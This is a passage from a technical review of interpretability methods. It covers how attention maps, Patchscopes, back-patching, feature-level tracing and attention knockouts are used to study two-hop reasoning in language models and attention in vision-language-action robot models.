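The evidence is correlational and consists of example maps without measurements. Attention may narrow because early layers find landmarks and later layers use them to select a destination. The model could also select the destination early and then attend to it while working out the exact coordinates, in which case the late attention would be a result of the choice.

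One control would keep the images the same and change the instruction from "go through the left door" to "go through the right door". If the deep layers select the destination, their attention should move to the other door. If the model uses landmarks to choose the door, blocking the shallow layers' attention to those landmarks should disrupt this movement.

In the deepest layers, the model also attended strongly to the word "STOP", which the prompt tells it to write when it has finished. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a final check on whether the task is complete. The word could also be an attention sink, and comparing its attention weight at the start and end of a route would help distinguish these explanations.

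Wei and colleagues tested the link between the two parts of the system by training the controller without the written coordinates, and performance fell clearly. This shows that the coordinates help the controller, but not how the large model found them.

### Two-hop questions about remembered facts

A language model can take two reasoning steps without attending to two places in the text. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then Yoko Ono as his spouse. Neither name is in the prompt, so an attention map cannot show a shift from one to the other. At most, it can show the last word, "is", attending to "Imagine".

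The researchers first removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" might only be associating the song with her. The researchers also checked that the model knew the first fact on its own.

They used a method called Patchscopes to find out when each name appeared. It inserts a token's vector from one layer into a different prompt, which leads the model to describe what the vector encodes. The table gives the average layer at which the method first produced each name, for questions the models answered correctly.

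| Model | Layers | Lennon, at "Imagine" | Lennon, at "is" | Ono, at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appears at "Imagine" well before the answer appears at the last token, "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that the models find the bridge at "Imagine" in early layers, pass the information to the last token, and find the answer there in later layers.

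The middle step is less clear. In three of the six models, the answer appeared at the last token earlier on average than the bridge. However, these averages cover different sets of questions, because Patchscopes found the bridge at the last token in only 34% to 75% of cases, so they neither confirm nor rule out the proposed order.

The researchers also found causal evidence that information moves between the two tokens. They blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers and checked whether the answer changed. This test or at least one of two methods of reading names from vectors detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. Because the range combines all three methods, it doesn't show how often blocking attention alone changed the answer.

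#### When the first hop finishes too late

Models sometimes recall each fact separately but fail to combine them. Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge may appear too late, when the remaining layers can no longer retrieve the second fact. On average, the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in correctly answered ones in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

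They tested the idea with back-patching, which takes a token's vector from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier one, and lets the model continue from there. This gives the model another chance to use the earlier layers. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the questions the models had first answered incorrectly.

However, a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some corrections could be due to chance. Inserting equally large but unrelated changes at the same pairs of layers would show how many corrections happen by chance.

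*Back Attention* (2025) gives a related explanation. When the model gets a question wrong, late layers can copy information that strengthens the bridge, so the model answers "John Lennon". When this happens at layer 28 of the model studied, only layers 28 to 31 remain to turn the bridge into the final answer.

SAT could fail for a similar reason. If it found R2's location only in layer 4, it would have no later layer in which to look up R7.

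### Two-hop questions about facts in the text

Attention maps can show more of the reasoning process when the prompt supplies both facts. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* tested LLaMA 2 7B on invented facts of the form "A is a species in the genus B" and "The genus B belongs to the family C", then asked for A's family. Adding one unrelated pair of facts about another species roughly halved the probability of the right answer.

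This is what would happen if the model guessed between the two families. The small three-layer transformer discussed earlier did this for part of its training, when the query in the last layer attended equally to all the candidates. Its prompts contained five chains, each with a bridge and an answer. Despite the uniform attention, it had already learned to exclude the bridges.

The value vectors made this possible. In the chain a→b, b→c, the token for b raises the score of b by, say, 1 because b ends the first link. The token for c raises the score of c by 1 and lowers that of b by 1, because b came earlier as the start of a link. The totals are 0 for b and 1 for c. The model had narrowed ten candidates down to five, although the attention map in its last layer suggested no preference.

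The researchers also skipped all the MLPs in the trained small model, and its accuracy hardly changed. This is causal evidence that the model solved the task almost entirely through attention, with one look-up per layer after an initial copying step.

The evidence for LLaMA is only behavioural, because the paper does not trace the look-ups inside the model. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one unrelated chain each, LLaMA also gave high probability to the right answer when prompts contained up to five chains in total. A model that had learned to look up the bridge and then the answer would generalise in this way, but a model using another method might too.

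### Tracing attention to features

An attention map shows where a head attended, but not what made the query and key match. Feature-level tracing, which researchers at Anthropic applied to language models in 2025, addresses this question.

The method uses features from sparse autoencoders like those that Spies and colleagues trained on maze solvers. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning. Suppose the query token's vector is the sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and a memory token's vector is the sum of features vₖ with strengths bₖ. If M again combines the query and key matrices, the score becomes

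s = Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢ bₖ (uᵢ M vₖᵀ) + remainder

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one from the query and one from the memory, contributes to the match. The remainder contains everything the features don't capture. The earlier split of a score, into what layer 3 retrieved and what the query already contained, identified the source of the information. This decomposition also identifies what kind of information it is.

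The following numbers are invented for two rooms in Opposite Ballet.

| Query feature | Memory feature | Added to R7's score | Added to R5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured dancer was in R2 | Room opposite R2 | 4 | 0 |
| Question asks for a dance | Frame shows a dance | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 7 | 3 |

If these were the only two rooms, R7 would receive 98% of the weight. The second pair of features adds 3 to R7's score but also adds 3 to R5's, so removing it would not change the weights. Only the first pair explains why the query attended to R7 instead of R5. A researcher who listed the largest terms for R7 alone could easily miss this, so the analysis has to compare the scores of several tokens.

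The number of terms is another difficulty. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens, and a large model has many heads. Showing only the largest terms keeps the result readable but can leave out an effect spread over many small ones. The remainder may also be large if the autoencoder misses something important.

Explaining an attention score also doesn't show what the head copied or whether the model used it. To find out, a researcher has to trace the features that pass through the value vectors and then test the path with an intervention, and even a complete trace covers only one input.

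Comparing models is even harder. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that autoencoders trained on separate models produce separate sets of features, so a feature in one model may have no obvious counterpart in another.

### Attention maps and knockouts in robot models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLA-Trace* compares attention maps with knockouts in two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on simulated tasks such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it.

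Both models first process the images and text, then generate an action. The researchers blocked links in all layers at each stage and recorded how often the robot succeeded in 200 attempts. LIBERO-10 is a set of long tasks, most with two parts, and LIBERO-Goal is another set from the same benchmark.

| Blocked attention | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal |
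|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 74.5% |
| Action to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Action to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text, and action to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 did just as well when its actions could not attend to the text, but it nearly always failed when images and text could not exchange information beforehand. The image tokens had probably absorbed the instruction by the time the model generated an action. An attention map would show the action attending to parts of the image, but not that those image tokens also contained information from the text.

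Knockout results can be misleading, as those for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 show. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to zero, but additionally blocking the action's access to the text raised it to 71.5%. The task is therefore possible without that exchange. A likely explanation is that text tokens processed without the images misled the model, while the scene alone was often enough to indicate the task.

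The effect of blocking text also depends on which text is blocked. Blocking all of it lowered π0.5's performance by an average of about 14 percentage points over four sets of tasks, but blocking only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3. The rest of the text is a start marker and a line break, so most of the loss may come from removing an attention sink. OpenVLA's text includes a fixed template around the instruction, so its complete failure without text doesn't show how much it used the instruction itself.

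#### What the maps suggested

The researchers also measured where the action's attention fell in the images. On LIBERO-10, the patch with the most attention was on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time in OpenVLA and 63% of the time in π0.5. The share of image attention on the robot and relevant objects was similar in the two models, at 59% in OpenVLA and 63% in π0.5. Blocking access to the images while the models generated actions lowered average success over the four sets of tasks from 70.5% to 23.4% in OpenVLA, and from 96.9% to 1.0% in π0.5. Neither attention measure would have predicted that π0.5 depended more on the images.

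By contrast, *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) plots attention from OpenVLA's middle layers and finds it diffuse, noisy and often on irrelevant background, whereas attention in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, falls clearly on the object named in the instruction. However, this study looks for attention to the named object, while the 96% figure from *VLA-Trace* also counts attention to the robot. When *VLA-Trace* compares the top tenth of patches with the relevant objects alone, the overlap is only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

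Attention also moved as the tasks progressed. In the moka pot task, it was on the stove in the first half and on the pot in the second. This resembles the shift from R2 to R7, but it happened over time as the robot moved and received new images, so it isn't evidence of two look-ups within a single pass through the layers.

The attention map also doesn't show that the instruction directed the model's attention. When researchers replaced the object named in an instruction, the robot often continued with the original task. The model may have learned which object usually comes next in a familiar scene, in which case its attention map would look the same as if it were following the instruction.

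Knockouts by layer did show that the models use their depth differently. In π0.5, blocking the action's access to images only around the most sensitive layer reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4%. OpenVLA had wider ranges of layers in which blocking the text reduced success to zero. These results show where the models need access to the images or text, but not whether one layer's look-up determines the next.

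*VLA-Trace* leaves activation patching to future work. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to the action-generating parts of π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7, to study how they process changes in an instruction's wording. Such tests are needed because a model can contain information that doesn't affect what the robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that probes decoded the information linking instructions to the scene with over 99% accuracy, and attributes the models' failures to later steps that turn this information into actions.
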